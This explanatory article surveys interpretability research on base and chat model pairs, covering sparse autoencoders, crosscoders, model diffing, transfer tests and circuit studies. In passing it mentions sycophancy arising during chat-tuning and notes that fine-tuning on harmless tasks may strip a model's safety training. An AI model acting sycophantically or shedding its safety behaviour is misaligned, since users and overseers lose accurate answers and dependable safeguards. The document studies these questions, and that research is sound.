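# What base and chat model pairs can show about fine-tuning when no training checkpoints are released

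## Base models, chat models and the missing checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network on a very large amount of general text, such as web pages and code. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, since pages full of questions are common on the web. Developers then train the base model further to produce a chat model that people can talk to, which they often label "instruct" or "it" (for instruction-tuned). Chat-tuning is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

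Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it and examine its internals. Google, Alibaba and Meta have often published a base model alongside its chat model. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, load both models and feed them the same text to find what chat-tuning changed. They can rarely load checkpoints saved between the two.

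### From base model to chat model

Chat-tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers gather example conversations with good answers and wrap them in a template, whose special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. They then train the model to predict the answers one token at a time. Each step differs from pretraining only in the text used. The training program measures how much probability the model gave to the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability.

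Developers then train the model on judgements of whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers train the model to write answers that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs without a second network, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. When a program can check an answer, as with arithmetic or code, the result of that check can serve as the reward.

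Recipes differ a good deal within this outline. Google's smallest Gemma 2 pair has become a standard test case for this research. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), Google put Gemma 2 through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and then model merging, which averages the weights of several models trained with different settings. The Gemma 2 chat model may well have weights that no training run ever passed through, so the change from base to chat can't be assumed to follow a single training path. For Gemma 4, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google kept an approach similar to Gemma 3's and added a thinking mode, in which the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. The Gemma 4 base model ends its output with a general end-of-text marker, while the chat model uses a marker that closes its turn.

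A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers routinely save checkpoints, if only to restart after a hardware failure, and a released model is a checkpoint they chose to publish. They usually don't publish the others. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their tuned versions, and for three of the six the developers had released a checkpoint after every stage of chat-tuning. OLMo 2 7B has four checkpoints: the base model, then the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Apertus 1.5 8B has five, with reinforcement learning before DPO and a separate alignment stage at the end. Three lines of training start from the OLMo 3 7B base model. One leads to a reasoning model, another leads to a conversational model, and the third applies reinforcement learning with no supervised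 stage.

The other three base models in that comparison, two sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 8B, each came with one final model and no intermediate checkpoints. Most outside researchers have to work with endpoint pairs like these.

More frequent checkpoints let researchers see when a model's features, its internal representations of particular concepts, form during pretraining. The finished base model alone doesn't show this timing. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) follows individual features through pretraining and reports that most begin to form around a specific point, while more complex patterns emerge later.

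### What a weight-only release contains

A current example is Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model's public download page. Google DeepMind publishes the family under the Apache 2.0 licence in "both pre-trained and instruction-tuned variants" and in five sizes, with layer counts, context lengths and code for running the models. The benchmark scores are for the instruction-tuned models. The company gives categories of pretraining data (web documents, code, mathematics, images) and a cutoff date of January 2025, but lists no downloadable dataset and no checkpoint from between the two variants. Google adds in the technical report that it filtered the chat-tuning data to remove, among other things, personal information, unsafe outputs and examples in which a model misidentifies itself. This gives outsiders some idea of what the chat model was not trained on, but they still can't tell which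 examples it was trained on or in what order.

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the chat model Qwen3.5-9B on separate pages. Qwen describes the base release as "model weights and configuration files for the pre-trained only model", but lists its training stage on the same page as "Pre-training & Post-training", which leaves some doubt about whether the model was only pre-trained. The chat model's release also consists of weights and configuration files, and Qwen lists Qwen3.5-9B-Base as its base model. Configuration files describe the network's structure, such as its number of layers, and contain no training history.

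Meta released Llama in much the same form, but in April 2026 it moved to a new family, Muse Spark, and in October it released an open-weight version, according to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Researchers cannot count on getting both the base and chat models. For the newer Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen offers the post-trained model and names no base model. Training data are even scarcer. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

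### Activations and superposition

Researchers can still measure a released model's activations. These are the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model computes for each token at each layer as it processes a text. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 1,000-token conversation produces about 131 million numbers.

The vectors that pass from layer to layer form the residual stream, which works as a running sum. Each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vector after layer 13 is therefore the token's starting vector plus whatever the first 13 layers added. Most comparisons between base and chat models use these vectors, often from a middle layer. Chat-tuning starts from an existing network and normally keeps its shape, so the two models have the same number of layers and vectors of the same length. This lets researchers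 compare each layer with the same layer in the other model, whereas matching layers between unrelated models is a problem in itself.

Reading such a vector one number at a time mostly fails, as does looking for a single neuron (one unit of the network) that stands for politeness and watching what chat-tuning does to it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and the interference between them stays tolerable if few features are active on any one token. As a result, a feature usually lies along a combination of many neurons, and each neuron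 takes part in many features, so a neuron's value alone means little.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on a finished model's activations to recover those directions. It learns a dictionary of entries called latents, typically many more than the activation vector has dimensions, and reconstructs each vector from only a few of them. Each latent has a direction in activation space, which is the same for every token, and a strength, which varies from token to token and is usually zero.

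Write *a* for the activation vector of one token. The encoder turns it into a list of strengths *f*, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation *â* of the original vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}) \qquad\qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The matrices W and the offsets b are what the SAE learns. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and this is how most latents come to be off. The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions, and the column for latent i appears below as d_i. Training minimises the following loss:

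$$L = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the vector and its approximation. The second is the L1 penalty on total strength, weighted by λ. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making every strength tiny and every direction long. Lindsey and colleagues write these equations for a more general dictionary that covers several layers or models, and the SAE is their one-layer case.

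Here is an invented example with two numbers per activation, three latents, no decoder offset and λ = 0.1. The activation is (3, 4.5).

| Latent | Encoder weights | Encoder offset | Result | Strength after ReLU | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only latent 3 is on. The decoder multiplies its direction by 5.4 and gets (3.24, 4.32), which misses the true vector by 0.24 in one number and 0.18 in the other. The reconstruction loss is 0.0576 + 0.0324 = 0.09, the penalty is 0.1 × 5.4 = 0.54, and the total is 0.63. An encoder that turned on latents 1 and 2, at strengths 3 and 4.5, would rebuild the vector perfectly but have a penalty of 0.75. Training minimizes the total, so it pushes the encoder to use only latent 3 and accept the small error.

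The penalty also pulls strengths below the values that give the best reconstruction. For example, lowering latent 3 from 5.4 to 5.35 makes the reconstruction slightly worse but the total loss slightly better (0.6275). This is harmless here, but in dictionaries that cover two models at once, the same kind of effect has led researchers to see differences between the models that were not there.

After training the SAE, researchers interpret a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly. If latent 3 activated mainly on apologies, they would call it an apology latent and refer to the concept of apology. The label is a human interpretation of those examples, so it can be wrong or cover only part of what the latent responds to.

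Researchers often judge a dictionary by variance explained, which measures how much of the variation in the activations its reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared reconstruction errors divided by the sum of the activations' squared distances from their mean, with both sums taken over many tokens. If the errors add up to 30 and the distances to 200, the dictionary explains 85% of the variance. Large components affect the score most, so a dictionary can score well and still miss a small component that changes how the model behaves. This is a concern when comparing two models that are mostly alike, because the difference between them may be such a component.

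The other number is L0, the count of active latents per token, which is 1 in the example above. A higher L0 raises the variance explained but makes each token harder to interpret, so two dictionaries are best compared at the same L0. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a dictionary on layer 13 of the Gemma 2 2B pair, with both tuned to an L0 of 100.

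### Model diffing, and what a before and an after can support

Model diffing means finding and interpreting the internal differences between two models. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in a 2024 note that, as far as they know, OpenAI's Clarity team was the first to state the problem, in 2018. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the note, belonged to that team and pitched the idea at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019, so this history comes from a participant. The team borrowed the name from software, where a programmer reviewing a new version of a program reads only the diff, the list of lines that changed. An auditor might likewise check a new model for safety by studying how it differs from one already in use.

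Chat-tuning looks like a good stage of training to study by comparing a model before and after it. Minder and colleagues note that it typically uses far less computing power than pretraining, so they expect its effects to be limited in scope and easier to study than a whole model. They also note that many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as sycophancy, often arise during chat-tuning.

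The analogy with software is weaker in one respect. Programmers normally keep every intermediate version, so a reviewer can look up when a line changed and what else changed with it. Researchers who have only a base model and a chat model lack that record. This may hardly matter for the audit that the Clarity team had in mind, because the auditor wants to know what the new model is like. It matters more when researchers treat the pair as a "before" and an "after" and draw conclusions about training. The post *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which describes a dictionary trained on the Gemma 2 2B pair, recommends the method because it can reveal "what changed as a model was fine-tuned". This could mean the net change from start to finish, which two endpoints can in principle show, or the course the change took, which they can't. Anthropic is more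 cautious about a diffing method that it applied to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and another model. The method found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material, but Anthropic says the method "does not determine" the origin of such features.

Suppose that a latent for refusing dangerous requests is strong in a chat model and absent from its base model. Researchers can test this by comparing the two sets of weights. Claiming that chat-tuning created the latent goes further, because the base model might represent the same concept in a form that the dictionary missed. Neither model contains a record of the order of events in training, which researchers would need to show that the latent formed during supervised fine-tuning, before the model learned to refuse politely. A latent that grew during supervised fine-tuning and vanished during RLHF would be missing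 from both models.

Views differ on what a base model and its chat-tuned version can show about training. One view is that chat-tuning mostly reuses concepts the base model already has, so comparing the two models shows those concepts being used in new contexts. Another is that chat-tuning also adds new concepts, and that a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once, can identify them. A third is that the two models cannot show how the change happened, however good the dictionary, because only the checkpoints between them would show the order in which mechanisms formed and any changes that appeared and later disappeared.

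## The view that chat-tuning mostly reuses what the base model already has

Web text is full of people who apologise, refuse, flatter, lie and explain, and a base model has to predict what they all write. The case for reuse starts from the premise that, by the end of pretraining, the network already represents most of what an assistant needs.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present a recent version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. Part of their evidence is that SAE features for sycophancy or sarcasm respond to pretraining text in which people show those traits, and also produce the traits in the Assistant when researchers add them to its activations. They also note that SAEs trained on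 a pretrained model typically work on the model after chat-tuning.

If the base and chat models use the same directions, a dictionary trained only on the base model's activations should reconstruct the chat model's activations nearly as well as one trained on the chat model's. Anyone with both models can test this prediction.

### Swapping the dictionaries

In July 2024 four interpretability researchers ran this test on three pairs of models, Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B. For each pair they trained one SAE on the base model's activations and one on the chat model's, using the same middle layer and text from the Pile, a large public dataset. Then they ran each SAE on the other model's activations.

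They scored the result partly by splicing, which means running the model up to the chosen layer, replacing each activation there with the SAE's reconstruction, and letting the remaining layers finish the computation. The later layers no longer receive whatever the SAE failed to capture, so the model's predictions get worse. The rise in cross-entropy loss measures how much worse. This loss is the average, over tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. A rise of 0.10 means that the model gives the right token roughly a tenth less probability than before.

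"Loss recovered" turns this into a percentage by comparing the spliced model with two others, the intact model and a model whose activations at that layer the researcher has set to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{clean}}$$

On the Pile, Mistral's chat model has a loss of 1.70 when intact and 10.37 with its activations set to zero. Splicing in the base model's SAE gives a loss of 1.80, which recovers 8.57 of the 8.67 difference, or 98.85%. The chat model's own SAE recovers 99.01%. Here are the scores on all three chat models, leaving out a small group of unusual tokens discussed below.

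| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Loss added by splicing | Variance explained | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | chat | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% | 101 |
| Mistral-7B | base | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% | 126 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% | 27 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% | 60 |
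| Gemma v1 2B | base | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% | 219 |

The gap between 98.85 and 99.01 looks small because the measure gives almost any SAE a high score. Its baseline is the model's loss when the residual stream is set to zero. The residual stream is the only channel through which earlier layers affect later ones, as Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Setting it to zero destroys the model. The resulting loss of 10.37 is what Mistral would get by spreading its probability evenly over all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and it makes the denominator of the fraction very large. An SAE that added ten times as much loss as the chat model's own SAE, 0.80 instead of 0.08, would still recover about 91%. The four researchers themselves call the zero baseline very unrealistic.

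Added loss is a better guide. On Mistral's chat model, the base SAE adds 0.10 to the loss and the chat SAE adds 0.08. The base SAE's figure is about a quarter higher but still small, which is good evidence for reuse. Variance explained supports reuse less strongly. The base SAE explains 60.9% and the chat SAE 69.2%, even though the base SAE had more latents active per token (126 against 101), which normally helps.

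For Qwen, the base SAE disturbed the chat model's predictions less than the chat model's own SAE did, and used fewer latents, but it explained far less of the variance in the chat model's activations. So a good part of what the base SAE missed can't matter much for predicting text from the Pile.

The base model's SAE also covers the chat model better than the chat model's SAE covers the base model, as one would expect if chat-tuning took a subset of the old directions and used them more. Splicing the Mistral chat SAE into the base model added 0.28 to the loss, against 0.12 for the base model's own SAE. This is weak support, though, because the chat SAE also had fewer latents active on the base model (72 against 95), which alone could explain some of the gap.

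One fair objection is that these results come from the Pile, which is pretraining text. A chat model continuing a web page has little occasion to behave like an assistant, so the two models should look most alike under these conditions. The researchers partly addressed this by having Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions and splicing in the SAEs on the answers alone. The base SAE did nearly as well as the chat SAE, adding 0.33 to the loss compared with 0.30 and explaining 49.7% of the variance compared with 54.4%. Both did badly in absolute terms, roughly tripling the chat model's low loss of 0.16 on its own answers. Loss recovered was above 97% for both.

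### Where the swap failed, and a cheap repair

The table omits tokens with extremely long activation vectors, which make up less than 1% of the total. In Mistral's chat model, they make up only about 0.2%, and nearly all are newlines or the marker that opens a text. In Qwen's chat model, they are all either that opening marker or within the first ten positions.

An SAE trained on one model fails to reconstruct the other model's activations on these outlier tokens, and the errors are large enough to dominate the overall score. When the outliers are included, the base SAE's variance explained falls from 60.9% to 32.2% on Mistral's chat model and from 59.2% to −160% on Qwen's. A negative score means that the reconstruction is further from the true activations than their average is. The outliers were filtered out because they are rare. That is reasonable for a claim about most text, but an SAE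 that can't reconstruct activations at the first token or at line breaks can't be spliced into a model for everyday use.

Transfer failed much more badly for Gemma v1 2B. Applying the base SAE to the chat model raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Applying the chat SAE to the base model activated 6,928 latents per token and raised the loss from 2.11 to 98.30, far worse than uniform guessing. Each SAE worked well on the model it was trained on, so poor SAE training doesn't explain the failure. The researchers' explanation is that this pair's base and chat weights are unusually far apart compared with those of other fine-tuned models. The reuse view therefore held for two of the three pairs, and the exception was a widely used open model.

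For the outliers there was a repair. The researchers took the Mistral base SAE and continued its training on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. With no tokens filtered out, the results on Mistral's chat model were:

| SAE | Loss recovered | Variance explained | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base SAE, unchanged | 98.38% | 32.2% | 170 |
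| Base SAE after 5 million more tokens | 98.75% | 65.4% | 86 |
| Chat SAE from scratch | 99.01% | 69.4% | 101 |

With less than 1% of the training, the adapted dictionary comes close to the one built from scratch and uses fewer latents. On Qwen, the same adaptation with 2.5 million tokens raised variance explained from −160% to 74.2%, compared with 76.2% from scratch. The experiments did not include Gemma, and they did not test whether the adapted latents were still as interpretable or how many kept the meaning they had in the base model. The results show that a good chat dictionary can be found close to the base dictionary, but a few hundred latents could have changed meaning during adaptation without showing up in any of these scores.

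### Later transfer tests

SAEs trained on the base model work better on the chat model in Gemma 2 than in its predecessor. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B. They then spliced each SAE into the chat model and tested it on 1,024 responses the chat model had written, which is a more demanding test than web text. The base SAEs raised the loss by almost as little as the chat SAEs did, but they again explained less of the variance.

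Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning might mostly "re-weight" features that the base model already has, while also adding some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. This would explain both findings, because the new features would worsen the variance score but barely change the loss. Their speculation is mostly consistent with the reuse view, though it allows for some new features.

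*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a smaller check, in which a Gemma Scope SAE made for the base Gemma 2 2B is applied to both the base and chat models on 409,000 tokens of web text. Splicing in the SAE added 0.8631 to the base model's loss and 0.8860 to the chat model's, a difference of under 3%. The paper treats this as evidence that the SAE transfers. But an added loss of 0.86 is large, more than eight times what the Mistral SAEs added to their chat model's loss, and an SAE this inaccurate may miss what chat-tuning changed.

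*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project write-up from an AI safety course, applies base SAEs to two models tuned for specialised tasks rather than for chat. On MetaMath, a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics problems, the added loss rose from 0.15 on the base model to 0.16, and variance explained fell from 68% to 58%, much the same pattern as with Mistral's chat model. On a version of Gemma v1 2B trained on Python code, the added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21. That model was fine-tuned from the Gemma chat model, so it started with whatever differences the chat model has from its base.

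The write-up also suggests a way to predict the outcome that takes little compute and doesn't require training or borrowing a dictionary. It measures the cosine similarity between the two models' activations on the same tokens, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair, but two pairs are too few to establish a rule.

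### Circuits that fine-tuning strengthened

Dictionaries describe what a model represents at one layer. Earlier work asked whether fine-tuning reuses the base model's circuits, the components that together carry out a task.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of objects. The model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer in box Q and so on through seven boxes, and must then complete "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B, Meta's base model, they found 72 attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) that perform this task. To show that these heads were enough, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages. Accuracy stayed at the full model's 0.66, where guessing would give 0.14.

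They then kept the same 72 heads, without any adjustment, in three models that other training had made from Llama-7B.

| Model | Trained further on | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | users' conversations with a chatbot | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, adjusting only a small add-on to the weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
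| FLoat-7B | the same arithmetic, adjusting all the weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of the same size scored about zero. Each group of heads also did the same job in all four models. Some heads work out the position of the box in question, others pass the position along, and the last group uses that position to look up the object.

The quality of the signal had improved. Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying the output of particular heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B while both models read the same text. When they copied the output of the last group of heads, Llama-7B reached the full accuracy of the tuned models. The tuned models' activations worked inside Llama-7B, even though training could have moved the information into directions that Llama-7B didn't use.

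Prakash and colleagues' result is one of the cleanest in favour of reuse, but only one of their three tuned models, Vicuna, resembles a chat model, and chat-tuning hardly improved its performance on the task. The other two, Goat and FLoat, did improve, but they needed more than the old circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched for these models' circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads, roughly the old 72 plus about a hundred others doing the same jobs. They acknowledge that they studied only one task in three tuned models, and they leave the question of when and how the strengthening happens to future work on the course of training.

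Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they controlled. In one experiment they trained a network to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. The network learned to get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the old ability back. The researchers call such a thin layer of change a wrapper. Simple classifiers could still recover the count of *a* from the network's intermediate activations after fine-tuning had apparently erased the ability to count it.

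They tested the same idea on models that write short children's stories, fine-tuning them to stop using plot twists. After only 30 steps of training to bring the twists back, 44% to 88% of the stories contained one again, depending on the method. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached 31%.

The wrappers appeared with the small learning rates that developers commonly use, but larger learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, could alter the underlying computation in some settings. If the wrapper finding carries over to large chat models, a developer who fine-tunes a model on a harmless task may accidentally remove its safety training, as Jain and colleagues point out.

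Later work qualifies this account. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that the earlier studies looked at tasks the base model could already do, where strengthening is the natural outcome. They chose arithmetic tasks that their base models did badly and ran the fine-tuning themselves, which gave them ten checkpoints to examine. The circuit's components stayed much the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components. This could still be called reuse, since the components were mostly in the base model already, but it is a weaker kind because the connections are a large part of what a circuit is.

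Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are a similar case. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, when a model stops, writes something like "wait" and tries another approach. They ran reasoning transcripts through the base Llama-3.1-8B and averaged its activations shortly before each backtracking point to get a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model built on that base made it backtrack much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. The reasoning model's version of the direction was close to the base model's (cosine similarity of about 0.74).

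So the direction existed before reasoning training, but it affected behaviour only afterwards. Ward and colleagues present the result as an existence proof from a single model. They add that the direction is active across a lot of text, including where no backtracking follows, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes the general claim in its title and tests it with a hybrid model. The base model writes the text, and an SAE on the reasoning model's activations determines when to add one of a set of directions to the base model's activations. Each direction induces one kind of reasoning step. If the hybrid performs like the reasoning model, then training mostly taught the model when to use reasoning steps that the base model could already produce.

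Some of the reasoning model's skill could enter through the directions themselves, because training adjusts them until the base model predicts the reasoning model's next token at points where the two models disagree. A defender of reuse can answer that a single vector holds very little information compared with billions of weights.

### What follows if the change is small

If chat-tuning mostly reuses what the base model already has, researchers lose fairly little by not having the training checkpoints. The concepts would have formed slowly during pretraining, and comparing the base and chat models would be enough to show where the chat model uses them. Dictionaries and circuits found in a base model would also work for every model tuned from it, with a little further training at most. Prakash and colleagues' lesson for developers is that making the base model safe matters more than it might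 seem, because later training builds on it.

In 2025, Minder and colleagues listed the studies by Prakash's and Jain's groups among those proposing that fine-tuning shifts and repurposes existing abilities, but wrote that "conclusive evidence for this claim remains elusive" because much of the work examined single circuits or toy models. Dictionary transfer covers far more of a model than a single circuit, but it doesn't answer a question that is important for chat models.

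Suppose a base model has a latent for refusing, which fires when a character in a story turns down an invitation. After chat-tuning, the same latent also fires when a user asks how to make a weapon. The base SAE already has this direction in its dictionary and reconstructs the chat model's activations as well as the base model's. Loss recovered, variance explained and L0 could all be the same for both models, although the chat model now refuses a request that the base model would have answered. Applying the base SAE to the chat model tests whether the old directions are enough to describe the new activations, but not whether the latents fire on the same tokens. A 2026 study of several model families argues that most of the change is in which tokens the latents fire on.

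One of the transfer tests did look at individual latents. The course project compared how strongly about a thousand latents in the Mistral SAE activated in the base model and in MetaMath on the same tokens, and found an average correlation of 0.958. In the Gemma pair the average was 0.39, though about a tenth of the latents had correlations above 0.8. The Mistral figure gives the reuse view some support, but the text came from the SAE's original training data. The same latents might have behaved differently on mathematics problems, where the effects of MetaMath's training would have shown.

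Good reconstruction can also hide a new concept. An SAE trained only on the base model has no latent for a concept the base model never represented. If that concept appears in the chat model's activations, the SAE approximates it with existing latents that point in roughly the same direction, and the rest becomes reconstruction error. On Mistral's chat model, the base SAE left 39.1% of the variance unexplained and the chat SAE left 30.8%. The difference of about eight points might come from old concepts at unfamiliar strengths or from concepts that chat-tuning created, and no test that relies on the base SAE can distinguish between these explanations.

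## The view that chat-tuning adds concepts a joint dictionary can find

An SAE trained only on the chat model might have a latent for a concept that chat-tuning added, but that latent would look like any other. Comparing its dictionary with one trained on the base model is unreliable, because two training runs can split even the same activations into different latents. A crosscoder avoids this comparison by learning one dictionary for both models, with a measure of how much each latent contributes to each model's activations.

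The view that crosscoders will find new concepts rests on the demands of chat. A chat model has to recognise where a user's message ends, answer as the Assistant, and detect when it should refuse a request or when the user has a fact wrong. A base model's training data includes such situations in other people's dialogue, but predicting web text creates little pressure to keep a dedicated representation of them, whereas chat-tuning does. On this view, a small share of the directions in a chat model's activations are new, and an auditor should look at those first. Crosscoders also require no prior guess about what changed, whereas a study of a single circuit begins with a task that the researchers chose.

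### One dictionary for two models

Researchers feed the same text to both models and record two activation vectors for every token, one from each model at the same layer. Call them *a*^base and *a*^chat. The encoder has separate weights for each model. For latent *i* it multiplies each vector by the matching weights, adds the two results and an offset, and applies ReLU as an SAE does:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^{base}\cdot a^{base} + e_i^{chat}\cdot a^{chat} + b_i)$$

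This gives one strength per latent per token, which both models share. The decoder then uses the strength twice, with a different direction for each model:

$$\hat{a}^{base} = \sum_i f_i\,d_i^{base} + b^{base} \qquad\qquad \hat{a}^{chat} = \sum_i f_i\,d_i^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error in both models plus a penalty on strength:

$$L = \|a^{base}-\hat{a}^{base}\|^2 + \|a^{chat}-\hat{a}^{chat}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^{base}\| + \|d_i^{chat}\|\right)$$

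Apart from the penalty, this is an SAE trained on the two vectors joined end to end. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, the joined vector has 4,608.

The sparsity penalty of an ordinary SAE trained on the joined vector would multiply each latent's strength by the length of its joined direction, whereas the crosscoder's penalty multiplies it by the sum of the lengths of its base and chat directions. Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. The joined direction has length √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, so the base direction adds only 0.005 to the multiplier. In the crosscoder it adds 0.1, twenty times as much, so training shrinks the base direction to zero unless it clearly improves the reconstruction of the base model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum for this reason among others, and recommend the joined length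 only when finding model-specific features doesn't matter.

The penalty favours latents that have a direction in only one model. This makes differences between the models easier to see, but Minder and colleagues later found that many latents that seem to exist only in the chat model are artefacts of the penalty.

A crosscoder gives each concept one strength shared by both models, so it treats a concept as common to both if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction differs between them. Lindsey and colleagues point out that earlier work fitting one dictionary to several layers instead treated a concept as the same if its direction was the same.

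### Scoring each latent

The decoder norm difference compares the lengths of a latent's two directions:

$$\Delta_{norm} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{chat}\| - \|d^{base}\|}{\max(\|d^{chat}\|, \|d^{base}\|)}\right)$$

The fraction runs from −1, when the latent has no chat direction, to 1, when it has no base direction. Adding 1 and then halving rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The three latents below are invented examples.

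| What the latent seems to represent | Length in base model | Length in chat model | Difference divided by the longer | Score | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bracket is about to close | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 / 1.00 = 0.05 | 0.525 | shared |
| Someone is talking to a phone's voice assistant | 0.80 | 0.04 | −0.76 / 0.80 = −0.95 | 0.025 | base-only |
| The user has stated something false | 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.25 = 0.96 | 0.98 | chat-only |

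Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if its score is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. At a score of 0.9, the base direction is a fifth as long as the chat direction, so a chat-only latent can still have a short base direction. A latent whose base direction is half as long as its chat direction scores 0.75, so it belongs to none of the three classes. Activation vectors tend to be longer in the Gemma 2 2B chat model than in its base model, so ordinary shared latents score slightly above 0.5.

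The score does not depend on where the directions point, so two directions of equal length at right angles still score 0.5, even though the two models would be storing the concept quite differently. Researchers therefore also check the cosine similarity of a shared latent's two directions.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues first used a crosscoder on a model and its base in October 2024. They trained one with 1 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They expected fine-tuning to have added or removed any features specific to one model.

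Comparing the lengths of the directions split the features into three clear groups, one for each model and one for both. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, so over 99% of the dictionary was not exclusive to either. Defenders of reuse can cite that percentage, but defenders of new concepts can reply that it is a poor measure of importance, because a few thousand features would be enough to explain the difference between a text predictor and an assistant.

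The content of these groups was harder to judge. Lindsey and colleagues found some features specific to the fine-tuned model notable. Some features specific to the base model represented the sort of human-assistant conversations that Anthropic trains Claude not to have, including one that activated on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. This fits the idea that fine-tuning replaces an older concept of an assistant, but Lindsey and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the examples and could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive features. They often found clear ones when they instead started from tokens that interested them and looked at which features were active there.

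Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. A few thousand did not, and some of these had a negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, though they did not investigate this in depth. If they are right, the experiment provides evidence for both views, though the few thousand repurposed features are fewer than the eight to ten thousand that are exclusive to one model or the other.

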